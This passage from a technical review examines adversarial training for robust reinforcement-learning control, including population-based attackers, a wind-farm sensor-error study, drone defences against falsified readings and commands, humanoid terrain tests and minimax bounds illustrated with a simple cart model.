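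Domain randomization had an advantage in the mass and friction tests because it trained on exactly those ranges. On HalfCheetah, it still did worse than ordinary training. The policy had learned to run well at very low friction, which made it worse over the rest of the range. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. With RAP, the designer doesn't have to choose this range but still has to set the attackers' limits.

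### How many attackers, and which ones to train on

On Hopper, the average return in the new combinations rose as the number of attackers increased to three, then generally declined up to eleven, the most that fit in the computers' memory. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each attacker got less of it as the population grew. With 100,000 simulated steps per update, each attacker gets about 33,000 steps in a population of three and about 9,000 in a population of eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the defender then learns to exploit poorly trained attackers, but they did not test this directly. *DiffFP* (2025), which trains agents for competitive tasks, also lists diminishing returns as a drawback of population methods, along with extra computation and sensitivity to how the attackers are tuned.

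The number of attackers needed depends on how hard it is to find one nearly as harmful as the worst possible one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where attackers are drawn at random. If each draw has a probability $\rho$ of being close enough, then $m$ draws all miss with probability $(1-\rho)^m$. A 95 percent chance of at least one success takes 59 attackers if $\rho$ is 5 percent, but about three million if $\rho$ is one in a million. A random neural network is unlikely to be close to the most harmful one, so Dong and colleagues train their attackers, and the calculation no longer gives the number needed.

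They also object to RAP's equal weighting. If nine attackers leave the defender with a return of 10 and the tenth reduces it to 0, the average is still 9, so training does little to fix the problem. The average over the three worst is 6.7. Their method keeps ten attackers and measures the defender's return against each. It then updates only the three most harmful and trains the defender against the three that are most harmful after the update. It uses three rather than only the worst because the worst attacker may represent an unlikely situation.

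Dong and colleagues let the attackers apply forces at chosen points on the body, as in RARL. After training, they froze each defender and trained new attackers against it. The normalized returns under these new attackers were as follows.

| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Ten, equally weighted (RAP) | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
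| Walker2d (two-legged) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Training a new attacker against each defender is a harder test than exchanging attackers, because the new attacker learns that defender's weaknesses. RAP was clearly better than training against a single attacker only on Hopper. On Walker2d, its defender scored 0.43 without a disturbance, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training, so it had probably not learned to walk well. The comparison may be unfair to RAP, because it used ten attackers, whereas three had worked best on Hopper.

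These results used TRPO. When Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, training against a single attacker worked about as well on Hopper (0.88) as training against the worst three of ten (0.87), and RAP scored lower (0.68). Training against the worst three still worked best on the other two robots, but the results varied widely between training runs. A designer can't assume that adding attackers will help with every learning algorithm.

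Performance also depends on which attackers are updated. When Dong and colleagues updated all ten attackers on Hopper, the return under a new attacker fell from 0.84 to 0.63. To their surprise, the defender then did badly even against the worst attacker from its own training. The method may also depend on continuous commands. In their slides *Robust Control via Adversarial Training*, Hsu and Pajic say that the improvement from a group of attackers is "not obvious" when the attackers choose among a few discrete actions.

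### Adding one best reply at a time

Another way to get a useful mixture is to keep old policies and calculate how often to use each. Policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method from research on games, does this in four steps.

1. Play every defender in the pool against every attacker in the pool, and record the returns in a table.
2. Calculate the equilibrium mixture for that table.
3. Train a new defender against attackers drawn from the mixture, and a new attacker against defenders drawn from it.
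4. Add both to the pools and repeat.

In the wind example, the first robot leans north and the first attacker blows from the north. The new attacker blows from the south, and in the next round the new defender leans south. The table now has two policies on each side, and at its equilibrium each side uses its two policies equally often. The next defender learns the wide stance, which is the best reply to that mixture. No attacker can then push the return below 7, so the search ends. If each player had trained only against the other's latest policy, they would have kept switching between north and south.

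In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to simulated robots, with an attacker that alters their sensor readings or commands. They argue that defenders become too cautious when the attacker can reverse a strong wind from one step to the next, so they let their attacker change the disturbance by only about a fifth of its maximum per step. In their tests, defenders trained against abrupt disturbances often failed when a disturbance persisted in one direction.

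Liang and colleagues trained new attackers from scratch against each finished defender. When the attackers altered the sensor readings gradually, their method earned returns that were on average 45 percent higher than the strongest alternative's. When the attackers altered the commands of a simulated humanoid, the advantage was 40 percent for gradual changes and 17 percent for abrupt ones. Most alternatives had not trained against gradual attackers, so the 45 and 40 percent figures don't isolate the effect of the pool. Their proof that the method approaches an equilibrium covers only games with a fixed number of discrete actions, while the robots' commands are continuous. PSRO can also need exponentially many rounds in some games.

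Two 2026 papers represent the mixture without a pool of separate policies. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against a probability distribution of attacks, and its analysis evaluates returns with a soft minimum,

$$f_\tau(X) = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-X/\tau}\right].$$

The value of $f_\tau$ is close to the average return $X$ over the attacks when $\tau$ is large, and close to the worst return when $\tau$ is small. For the leaning robot in an evenly mixed wind, the average is 5, while $f_\tau$ is 3.8 at $\tau = 10$ and 0.7 at $\tau = 1$. The wide stance gets 7 at any $\tau$. The paper proves convergence to a unique equilibrium, but only for an idealised version with exact updates.

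*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) gives a single policy an action distribution with several peaks, so an attacker could put half its probability on a strong north wind and half on a strong south wind. The paper criticises training whole ensembles for needing too much data. But to imitate a persistent wind, such an attacker would also have to remember which direction it had chosen, or its pushes would cancel out again. Vinitsky and colleagues asked whether RAP's benefits would disappear if a single attacker could mix strategies, for instance by taking a random number as an input, and that question still seems to be open.

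### Three training schedules on a wind farm

In a wind farm, a turbine slows the wind for those behind it. A central controller can turn the front turbine slightly out of the wind to steer its wake aside, but it needs correct sensor readings. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) trains controllers for two simulated turbines against an attacker that falsifies these readings. The attacker can shift the measured wind direction by up to 10 degrees, wind speed by 4 metres per second and power by 0.5 megawatts, and can also falsify the turbines' measured angles. Each error can change by at most a tenth of its limit per 10-second step. The controller's reward is the farm's power compared with that of a farm that doesn't steer its wakes.

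Quick and colleagues compare three schedules.

- In the arms race, each new defender trains only against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trains against that defender.
- In synthetic self-play, each new defender trains against all earlier attackers and against random sensor noise, with one opponent drawn for each run.
- In self-play, one defender and one attacker learn at the same time.

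A cross-evaluation matrix compares the agents. It is the game's payoff table, filled in with measured returns. Each row is a defender from one stage of training, and each column is an attacker. Extra columns contain correct readings and random noise, and an extra row contains a conventional controller that calculates the best angles with its own simulation. Each cell gives the average reward in five standard wind conditions. A defender that has overfitted does well against the attacker it trained with and badly in the rest of its row. The column for correct readings shows whether later defenders have forgotten how to work without an attack.

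The arms race caused this kind of forgetting. The defender from round 6 could no longer cope with random noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer cope with correct readings. Synthetic self-play gave the best results with correct readings and with noise in nearly all rounds, as one would expect of a defender that keeps training against noise and earlier attackers.

The arms-race matrix is also biased against the defenders on its diagonal. Attacker $n$ trains against defender $n$ after that defender is fixed, so the defender looks weak there however good it is in general. In self-play neither side trains last, yet training still settled into a state in which the attacker dominated.

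Quick and colleagues did not test why, but their set-up suggests some reasons. In all three schedules the attacker observes the true readings while the defender sees only the falsified ones, but in self-play the defender also has to learn while its opponent keeps changing. Self-play used one simulator instead of six, so each update drew on fewer and probably less varied wind conditions. The attacker may also have become too strong for the defender to learn from, the problem that Lee and Lee address by restraining the attacker.

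For the final comparison, Quick and colleagues picked the best defender and the most harmful attacker from each schedule, and added a controller trained only with random noise. The arms-race defender's worst result was still 7.9 percent more power than a farm without steering, while the noise-trained controller's worst was 39 percent less. In one attack, a false reading of zero power at the rear turbine led the noise-trained controller to command angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine. The conventional controller never did much worse than a farm without steering, because its design limits how far false readings can turn the turbines.

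It is unclear which schedule produces the strongest attackers. Attackers trained by self-play did the most harm to the conventional controller and to the defenders from their own schedule, but those trained in the arms race did the most harm in the final comparison. The ranking of the defenders is also uncertain. The winning arms-race defender came from round 7, and those from neighbouring rounds were much less reliable, so a designer would have to evaluate every round to find it. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary a great deal between random seeds and would almost certainly differ if they repeated the training.

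### Attackers that harm one defender and not another

A cross-evaluation matrix can reveal only the weaknesses that its attackers exploit. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 attackers of one type against each of six kinds of defender. The attackers falsified sensor readings and differed only in their learning settings, such as the size of each update step. For each kind of defender, Andam and colleagues listed the settings that produced the most harmful 5 percent of attackers. The six lists had little in common, so a designer who tunes an attacker against one defender and reuses the settings against another may overestimate the second defender's robustness.

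They then tested every defender against 2,328 trained attackers of three types. On HalfCheetah, a defender trained in alternation with a single attacker had a return of 5,401 without an attack and 343 against the worst attacker. A method that trains no attacker, and instead minimises a bound on the loss from any false reading within the limit, fell only from 4,054 to 4,028. No method held up as well on Hopper, where the best, Andam and colleagues' own, fell from 2,600 to 1,569.

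## Tests on disturbances absent from training

Andam and colleagues tested their defenders only against attackers that falsified sensor readings, the same kind of disturbance the defenders had trained against. Their tests therefore don't measure how a defender would cope with a worn motor or a slippery floor.

### What a fair test needs

To test whether an agent can withstand unknown disturbances, a designer needs a held-out disturbance, one that neither the attacker nor the designer supplied in training. The disturbance can be new in size, as when Lee and Lee pushed the single pendulum with forces of 4 and 6 after training against an attacker limited to 2.5. It can also have a new pattern, or enter through a channel that was not disturbed in training. Withstanding a new size or pattern is only weak evidence that the agent will withstand a disturbance through a new channel.

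A fair test has five other requirements.

- Someone trains a new attacker against the finished defender to search for its remaining weaknesses. Wu and colleagues do this when they compare their method with five others on four simulated tasks, and *UACER* (2025), which trains defenders with a group of critics, uses the same test.
- The same learning algorithm also trains a defender without an attacker. Otherwise, the improvement may come from a better algorithm or a larger network.
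- Another defender trains on random disturbances with the same channels and bounds. Without it, nobody can tell whether the attacker's search helped or whether any practice with disturbances would have done as well.
- Each method gets several training runs, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different policies.
- The designer reports the score without any disturbance, since a robot that barely moves may be hard to knock over.

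The size of the test disturbance can also change which method looks best. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of tasks for testing robustness, notes that raising the noise parameter from 0.1 to 0.15 can noticeably change how an algorithm such as PPO performs, so it is safer to test several sizes than one.

### RARL's tests in 2017

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task, both with RARL and with TRPO alone. They then tested the policies without disturbances, against new adversaries, and on robots with altered mass or friction.

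The undisturbed returns of the best policy from each method were as follows.

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

In undisturbed conditions, RARL's best policy was 7 to 8 percent better than the best policy trained without it on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and about 1 percent worse on Swimmer and Hopper. The average over all 50 policies was higher with RARL on all four tasks. On Hopper, the policies also varied much less, so RARL mainly reduced the number of poor training runs. A designer who trains 50 policies and keeps the best would therefore gain nothing from RARL on Hopper without disturbances.

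For the second test, Pinto and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new attacker against it. The RARL policies did better than the TRPO policies, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to RARL's training against similar attackers. The new attackers applied new patterns of force, but at the same points on the body as in training.

The tests with altered robots are more informative about unknown disturbances, because both methods trained with standard masses and friction, and RARL's attacker could only apply forces. After training, Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the torso (or of the pole), the friction, and, on two robots, both at once. RARL's policies earned higher returns than the other method's for most combinations of mass and friction. This supports the idea that training against forces can prepare a defender for errors in a simulator's parameters.

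The attacker's behaviour on Hopper suggests how adversarial training can prepare a defender for disturbances absent from training. While the robot's foot was on the ground, the attacker pushed against gravity, reducing the friction between foot and floor. The defender therefore practised on something like a slippery floor, although the friction coefficient stayed the same. While the robot was in the air, the attacker pushed horizontally to slow it down.

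These experiments meet every requirement on the list except that they lack a comparison policy trained with random forces of the same strength at the same points. They show that training with RARL's attacker was better than training without disturbances, but they can't show that the attacker had to learn. Vinitsky and colleagues, however, found almost no benefit from a single attacker that changed motor commands instead of applying forces.

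*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) includes a task in which a three-fingered robot claw has to turn an object by more than 180 degrees within 40 steps while an attacker adds disturbances to the joint commands. The claw trained against an attacker earned more reward than one trained without, both under a learned attack and under random noise, which the attacker had not supplied. The learned attack also harmed the claw trained without an attacker more than random noise did, but a disturbance that does more harm in a test is not necessarily better for training. Whether training against a learned attacker works better than training on random noise remains open, because no claw was trained on random noise for comparison.

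### An aircraft with errors in its aerodynamics

Marquis and colleagues include the random-disturbance baseline, in which controllers trained with random changes to the same six aerodynamic coefficients that the attacker alters. The limits on the size and rate of the changes were also the same, and came from flight data. After 500 rounds of training, the four controllers of each kind had the following average distances from the path in metres, sorted from best to worst.

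| Training | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 4.51 | 4.77 | 5.15 | 5.31 |
| Learning attacker | 4.05 | 4.12 | 4.22 | 4.45 |

Every controller trained against the attacker did better than every controller trained on random disturbances. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen in one of 70 such experiments, so the advantage is probably real despite the small groups. Adversarial training reduced the largest deviation during a flight from 8.81 to 6.46 metres, a greater improvement than in the average deviation. Randomly trained controllers occasionally strayed by as much as 25 metres, while adversarially trained ones rarely exceeded 15.

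Adversarial training also used twice as many simulated steps. But more training alone would probably not have closed the gap, because the controllers trained with random disturbances strayed slightly further after 500 rounds than after 100.

The test attacker had trained against a conventional controller designed from the aircraft's equations. This treats the two groups equally, but an attacker trained against each finished controller would be a harder test. The test attacker also acted through the same channel and within the same bounds as the disturbances in training, so only the pattern of the disturbance was new.

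A second comparison produced much more impressive results. Marquis and colleagues trained another controller against an attacker, this time for 1,000 rounds, and compared it with the conventional controller over 1,000 flights in each condition.

| Average distance from the path | Random disturbances | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, adversarial training | 2.29 m | 2.77 m |
| Conventional controller | 4.98 m | 5.96 m |

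The learned controller's error was less than half as large, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training against the attacker. The two controllers differ in almost everything, and the comparison didn't include a controller trained for 1,000 rounds with random disturbances. The adversarially trained controller already had the smaller error under random disturbances. Replacing these with the attacker raised both controllers' errors by about a fifth, so in relative terms it was no less sensitive to the attack. The best estimate of the benefit of training against the attacker is therefore the reduction in error from 4.94 to 4.21 metres in the first comparison, about 15 percent.

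All the flights included wind of 3 to 7 metres per second, gusts and sensor noise, so there is no score for undisturbed flight. Marquis and colleagues have not yet tested the controller on a real aircraft, and they warn that other settings could give different results.

### Walking robots in simulation and on real floors

Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, tested adversarial training on TopA, a two-legged robot that is 70 centimetres tall and weighs 20 kilograms. Its knee and ankle motors are linked, and many simulators leave out this link for simplicity. Maslennikov and colleagues trained one policy with the simplified model, one with the accurate model, and one with the accurate model and an attacker. The attacker altered the requested walking speed and the robot's estimate of which way is down, and pushed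 its feet.

In simulation, they then applied constant forces of up to 30 newtons to the torso, where the attacker could not push. They measured how long the robot stayed up, stopping each run after 10 seconds. The average was 4.77 seconds with the simplified model, 8.48 with the accurate one and 9.71 with the attacker added. Correcting the known error in the simulator added three times as many seconds as the attacker did. However, because of the time limit, the attacker could have added at most 1.52 seconds, and it added 1.23. The torso forces were also not entirely new, since all three policies had trained with random pushes.

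Adversarial training made a bigger difference when the requested speed changed at random. At the highest noise level, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 runs with adversarial training and 12 without it. At the lowest level, the results were similar, with 98 successes with adversarial training and 100 without it. But this type of disturbance wasn't entirely new, because the attacker had also altered the requested speed during training.

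Without disturbances, the policy with adversarial training followed the requested motion more accurately than the policy without an attacker in five of six directions, and slightly less accurately when walking backwards. Maslennikov and colleagues list the policy without an attacker as falling when it walks forward undisturbed at 0.5 metres per second, yet it completed all 100 runs at the same speed with mild noise. This is hard to explain, but they don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the fall may have been bad luck.

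On the real robot, both policies with the accurate model completed an indoor course of about 100 metres over tiles and wood, past glass doorframes and through narrow corridors. The policy with the simplified model failed. The policy without an attacker took about 6 minutes (about 0.28 metres per second), and the one with adversarial training took 3.1 minutes (about 0.54 metres per second). The attacker's contribution here was a faster walk rather than fewer falls. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, because the defender received another 1,000 iterations in its rounds against the attacker, on top of an initial 1,000.

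The humanoid experiments of Zhang, Cao and colleagues provide a stronger hardware test because they have a closely matched random baseline. Their attacker alters sensor readings and motor commands, as well as the robot's map of the ground, the strength of the motors and the settings of the joint controllers. The baseline, domain randomization, varies the same things within the same limits. The success rates in simulation were as follows.

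| Training | Random disturbances | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The zeros show that an agent can survive random disturbances in 94 percent of runs and still have no protection against planned ones within the same limits. The 95.7 percent result is less conclusive because Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't describe training a new attacker against the finished defender. The defender may have learned to counter only the attacker it trained against.

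They then tested the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 attempts on each terrain. No adversary acted on the robot in these trials, but it had to cope with any differences between the simulator and the real world.

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Selective attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes (30 degrees) | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs (16 cm steps) | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
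| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The differences on slopes and stairs are larger than chance would easily produce. Those on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance, though all five differences are in the same direction. Many of the falls with domain randomization happened where two terrains met. The robot's laser scanner had trouble detecting thin ridges there, so its map of the ground was wrong. The robot with adversarial training coped better with the ridges. Although it had not trained on them, its attacker had often falsified the map, which may have prepared it for the errors they caused.

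The robots also imitated a 48-second dance. The one trained with domain randomization lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the other finished.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues also compared their selective attacker, which is penalized for each step on which it acts, with a constant one. As they raised the limits on the disturbance, robots trained against the constant attacker quickly performed worse in undisturbed conditions and fell below robots trained with domain randomization. This performance declined more slowly with the selective attacker. The penalty needs tuning, because if it is too high, the attacker rarely acts and the defender learns little.

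All four studies of moving machines in the table below also trained the same kind of learner without a learning attacker, but none met every requirement. The table describes the first comparison for the aircraft.

| | What was new in the test | New attacker against finished defender | Random baseline in the same channels | Training runs per method | Undisturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL, 2017 | Mass, friction | Yes | No | 50 | Yes |
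| Aircraft | Pattern | No | Yes | 4 | No |
| Biped | Force on the torso, real floor | No | No | Not reported | Yes |
| Humanoid | Real terrain | Not described | Yes | Not reported | Yes |

### Drone defences without a learning attacker

Two recent defences for drones replace the learning attacker with scripted attacks and give the defender extra information about them during training.

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) considers a quadcopter whose sensors an attacker manipulates, for instance by sending false GPS signals or disturbing the gyroscope with sound. The controller is trained in two stages.

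1. A teacher network receives the sensor readings together with facts that only the simulator knows, namely which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. It condenses all this into 20 numbers and an estimate of their uncertainty, from which a policy learns to fly with PPO.
2. A student network learns to produce the same numbers from the last 200 steps of sensor readings alone. The policy stays as it is, and the drone flies with the student.

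The student can recognise a false reading because readings from a real flight have to be consistent with each other over time. If the GPS position drifts sideways while the accelerometer and gyroscope indicate level flight, one of the sensors is wrong.

Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with a version of RARL whose attacker alters sensor readings. Without attacks, ARMOR reached the same reward as an ordinary controller. Under attacks, it reached a reward of 2,100 in fewer than 600,000 training steps, while RARL needed nearly 1,200,000. When they attacked the five kinds of sensor one at a time, they reported that ARMOR completed 88 percent of missions, though the five rates they list average 87. RARL completed 83 percent in the same test, and neither crashed. Under attacks that grew slowly, ARMOR completed 81 percent and RARL 63 percent.

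The difference was far larger for sensors that had not been under attack during training.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | RARL: missions completed | RARL: crashes | ARMOR: missions completed | ARMOR: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

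An ordinary controller completed no missions and always crashed under the GPS and gyroscope attacks. Adversarial training on one sensor therefore prevented some crashes when another sensor failed, but the drone almost never reached its goal.

ARMOR's policy benefits from a memory of 200 steps, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues had already found that memory helps against false readings. Dash and colleagues don't test a RARL defender with the same memory, so the table can't separate the effect of memory from that of the attacker. It therefore doesn't show that training against a learning attacker leaves a defender able to withstand only a narrow range of disturbances.

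*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) deals with an intruder in the drone's software who overwrites commands after the policy has computed them. It uses the same teacher and student scheme and adds a monitor, a small network between the policy and the motors. The monitor tries to restore the original command from the student's summary of the recent flight, the possibly altered command and a prediction of the drone's next state.

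The four commands are pitch for moving forwards and backwards, roll for moving sideways, thrust for climbing, and gain for overall speed. When Salehi and Pattabiraman attacked one command at a time, ASGARD completed 95 percent of missions without a crash, compared with about 50 percent for ARMOR. When they attacked all four at once, ASGARD completed 67 percent and ARMOR none.

They also trained ASGARD and ARMOR with attacks on a single command and tested them with attacks on the other three. The next table adds results from their main test for a plain controller with no encoder or monitor.

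| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Plain controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 19% | 18% | 80% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| Pitch | Gain | 64% | 80% | 91% |
| Gain | Pitch | 18% | 16% | 44% |
| Gain | Roll | 19% | 14% | 81% |
| Gain | Thrust | 61% | 64% | 96% |

ASGARD completed 77 percent of missions on average after training on pitch attacks and 74 percent after training on gain attacks. ARMOR averaged 49 and 31 percent, about the same as the plain controller's 48 and 33. ASGARD's results varied widely between types of attack. Training on pitch attacks did not help it at all against thrust attacks, and after training on gain attacks it failed in more than half of the missions with pitch attacks.

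ASGARD's success against new attacks may be due to its monitor receiving the same student's summary that the policy uses to compute its command. In principle, the monitor could learn to recompute the command from this summary and ignore the altered one, which would protect the drone from any pattern of changes to the commands. This would not protect it from a propeller losing power or an intruder overwriting the monitor's output, because both interfere after the monitor has processed the command.

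Salehi and Pattabiraman left RARL and all other methods with a learning attacker out of their tests because ARMOR had outperformed such methods, but that earlier comparison used attacks on sensors. Tessler and colleagues' two methods, which train a defender against altered commands, would have been more relevant.

The two drone studies show that a designer can train useful protection against scripted attacks without a learning attacker, and that some of this protection carries over to other channels. But the designer has to write and label the attacks, which brings back part of the list that RARL was meant to replace. Neither study trained an attacker against its finished controller, so either controller could have weaknesses that the scripted attacks missed. The humanoid trained with domain randomization seemed robust until a learned attacker made it fail every time, and Leiva-Vélez and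 colleagues found a similar but less severe weakness in a lunar lander with random training. A designer therefore still needs a learning attacker to test the controller, even if training turns out not to require one.

### Which unknown disturbances the tests covered

Researchers have tested unknown values of known parameters most often, usually by changing mass and friction in a simulator. Adversarial training helped in many of these tests, but its advantage over domain randomization depended on the robot and on the range of values. Researchers have also thoroughly tested new disturbance patterns in a channel used in training, using random noise and attackers that the defender had not trained against. For these patterns, the aircraft study gives the cleanest estimate of the benefit of training against a learning attacker, which was moderate.

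There is much less evidence on disturbances that enter through new channels, and the results differ. Training against forces also helped agents handle changed masses and friction in RARL's tests, and training against pushes on the feet seems to have helped TopA withstand pushes on the torso. But training against false GPS readings hardly helped RARL's drone when the gyroscope was wrong. One possible reason is that a changed mass acts much like a force, whereas a fault in a different sensor requires the defender to rely less on readings it has learned to depend on. This explanation fits the results, but the drone result comes from a single simulator, and none of these studies trained a defender against forces and then tested it with false readings, or the other way round.

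The tests also leave out how disturbances develop over time. The longest scripted attacks on the drones lasted two and a half minutes, far too short to represent gradual wear. None of the studies broke a part during a run or tested whether the defender could continue without it.

Only the real floors and terrain under TopA and the G1 produced disturbances that nobody had chosen in advance. In those trials, the researchers could count falls or measure times but didn't know exactly which disturbances the robots had met. No one tried to sabotage the real robots, and the simulated drones faced only the kinds of attack their defences were designed for. ARMOR assumes that the intruder can't reach the onboard software, and ASGARD assumes that the sensor readings can be trusted. An intruder who can overwrite a drone's commands might well be able to falsify its readings too, and neither study tested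 both attacks together.

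## Why a trained attacker cannot cover every disturbance

A test can try only some disturbances, but a game between defender and attacker can in principle cover a whole set at once. Let $W$ be the set of disturbances that the attacker can produce, and $J(\pi,w)$ the average return of the defender $\pi$ under the disturbance $w$ in the simulator. Then

$$J(\pi,w) \;\ge\; \min_{w' \in W} J(\pi,w') \qquad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W.$$

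If training has found the defender that maximizes the right-hand side, then the right-hand side is the value of the game, and no disturbance in $W$ can push the simulated return below that value. Vinitsky and colleagues describe this as a worst-case bound for the specified set of perturbations.

The bound applies to the average return, so a single run can still fall below it. The bound fails if the real disturbance lies outside $W$, if training did not find the worst member of $W$, or if the simulator is wrong about the motion or the return. For example, Xu and Tran's simulator could not represent a wheel breaking, so a policy that wrecked the real cart counted as a success.

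### When the search stops at the wrong attack

RARL uses the return against its trained attacker in place of the minimum return over $W$. Since the trained attacker produces only some of the disturbances in $W$, this return can be higher than the minimum but never lower. The designer therefore learns that the return can fall at least this low, but not how much further it could fall.

The one-dimensional cart shows how misleading this can be. Its next position is $x + u + w$, and the defender plays $u = -kx$. Suppose the track ends 1.5 from the mark and the attacker has one adjustable number $c$ between −1 and 1. A positive $c$ pushes the cart away from the mark with strength $c$, while a negative $c$ pushes it towards the mark with strength $|c|$, so that it overshoots. For $k = 0.618$, the cart settles $1.62c$ from the mark in the first case and swings $0.72|c|$ to either side of it in the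 second.

An attacker that starts at $c = 0.1$ and learns in small updates reaches $c = 1$, which drives the cart off the track in three steps. One that starts at $c = -0.1$ also does more harm the harder it pushes, so it ends at $c = -1$. It stays there because, to reach the better attack at $c = 1$, it would have to pass through $c = 0$, where it does no harm. The largest distances from the mark are then as follows.

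| Defender | Attacker stuck at $c = -1$ | Attacker at $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.618$ | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| $k = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Against the stuck attacker, the defender with $k = 0.618$ seems to have half the track to spare. It even looks safer than the defender with $k = 1$, although only the $k = 1$ defender stays on the track under every push within the limit.

Training ten attackers, each starting from a random value of $c$, would almost certainly expose this weakness, but nobody knows how many are needed when the attackers use neural networks.

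### Unmodelled effects as forces

An attacker that can push hard enough in every direction also covers effects that nobody listed, because any error in the simulator's motion is equivalent to some extra push. Lutter and colleagues use an attacker on the state in this way to represent physics missing from the simulator, alongside separate attackers for the motors, sensors and physical parameters. In tests on a real cart-pole and a real rotating pendulum with added weights, their method was more robust than standard deep reinforcement learning and than the same method without an attacker.

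Most attackers can't produce every kind of disturbance. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that an attacker that alters the commands cannot represent large changes in mass or friction. Even an attacker that applies a force to the body may miss some disturbances. In Lee and Lee's double pendulum, the attacker applies one sideways force to the upper link, while a change in the masses alters the motion of the cart and both links. CoDRA did badly with a heavy upper link and a light lower one, and RARL, trained against the same force, did even worse.

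The benchmark *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 17 robust learning algorithms, including RARL, under 273 configurations of disturbances. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups performed much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it helped. Training against one kind of disturbance can therefore protect against others, but a designer can't rely on this without testing.

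### A delay of one step

A late sensor reading is a common fault that applies no force to the machine. Suppose the defender on the cart receives each position one step late. Without other disturbances, the cart then moves by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}.$$

Substituting $x_t = z^t$ gives $z^2 - z + k = 0$. For $k$ above 1/4, this equation has two complex solutions of size $\sqrt{k}$, so the cart swings back and forth, and the swing shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ each step. The next table tracks a cart that a shove has just moved from 0 to 1.

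| | $k = 0.618$ (no attacker) | $k = 0.758$ ($g^2 = 4$) | $k = 1$ (harshest attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor per step without the delay | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Factor per step with the delay | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Positions with the delay, steps 0 to 6 | 1, 1, 0.38, −0.24, −0.47, −0.33, −0.03 | 1, 1, 0.24, −0.52, −0.70, −0.31, 0.22 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 |

The defender trained against the harshest attacker returns to the mark fastest when readings are timely, but it never settles with the delay. For the defenders with $k = 0.618$ and $k = 0.758$, the delayed swing shrinks to a hundredth of its initial size in about 19 and 33 steps respectively, so training against forces has reduced the tolerance of delay.

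This happens although the delay is itself equivalent to a force. The equation above can also be written as

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + k\,(x_t - x_{t-1}),$$

so an attacker that remembers the last position can imitate the delay with the push $w_t = k(x_t - x_{t-1})$. At $k = 1$ this push never exceeds 1 in the run above. An attacker with a force limit of 1 therefore covers the delay, and the minimax bound holds: the worst push of that size can keep the cart at a distance of 1, and the delayed cart never goes further. But the bound limits only the worst outcome in the set. Raising $k$ from 0.618 to 1 reduced the worst distance from 1.62 to 1, while the outcome under this particular disturbance went from a swing that dies out to one that never does.

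The small-gain theorem doesn't help either. The delay causes an error equal to the difference between the last command and the current one, which can be twice as large as the commands. At $k = 1$, the theorem allows an error of at most 0.71 times the size of the commands.

With a delay of two steps, the swing stays constant at $k = 0.618$. It grows by about 6 percent per step at $k = 0.758$ and by 15 percent at $k = 1$. When the swing grows, the push needed to imitate the delay eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so the minimax bound no longer applies.

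The same conflict can occur in systems other than this cart, such as Doyle's 1978 example, which showed how fragile a controller designed for Gaussian noise can be. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that an agent becomes more robust on this example when it gets less reward for rejecting disturbances well. The paper instead recommends randomly perturbing the commands during training, which also increased the safety margin on this example.

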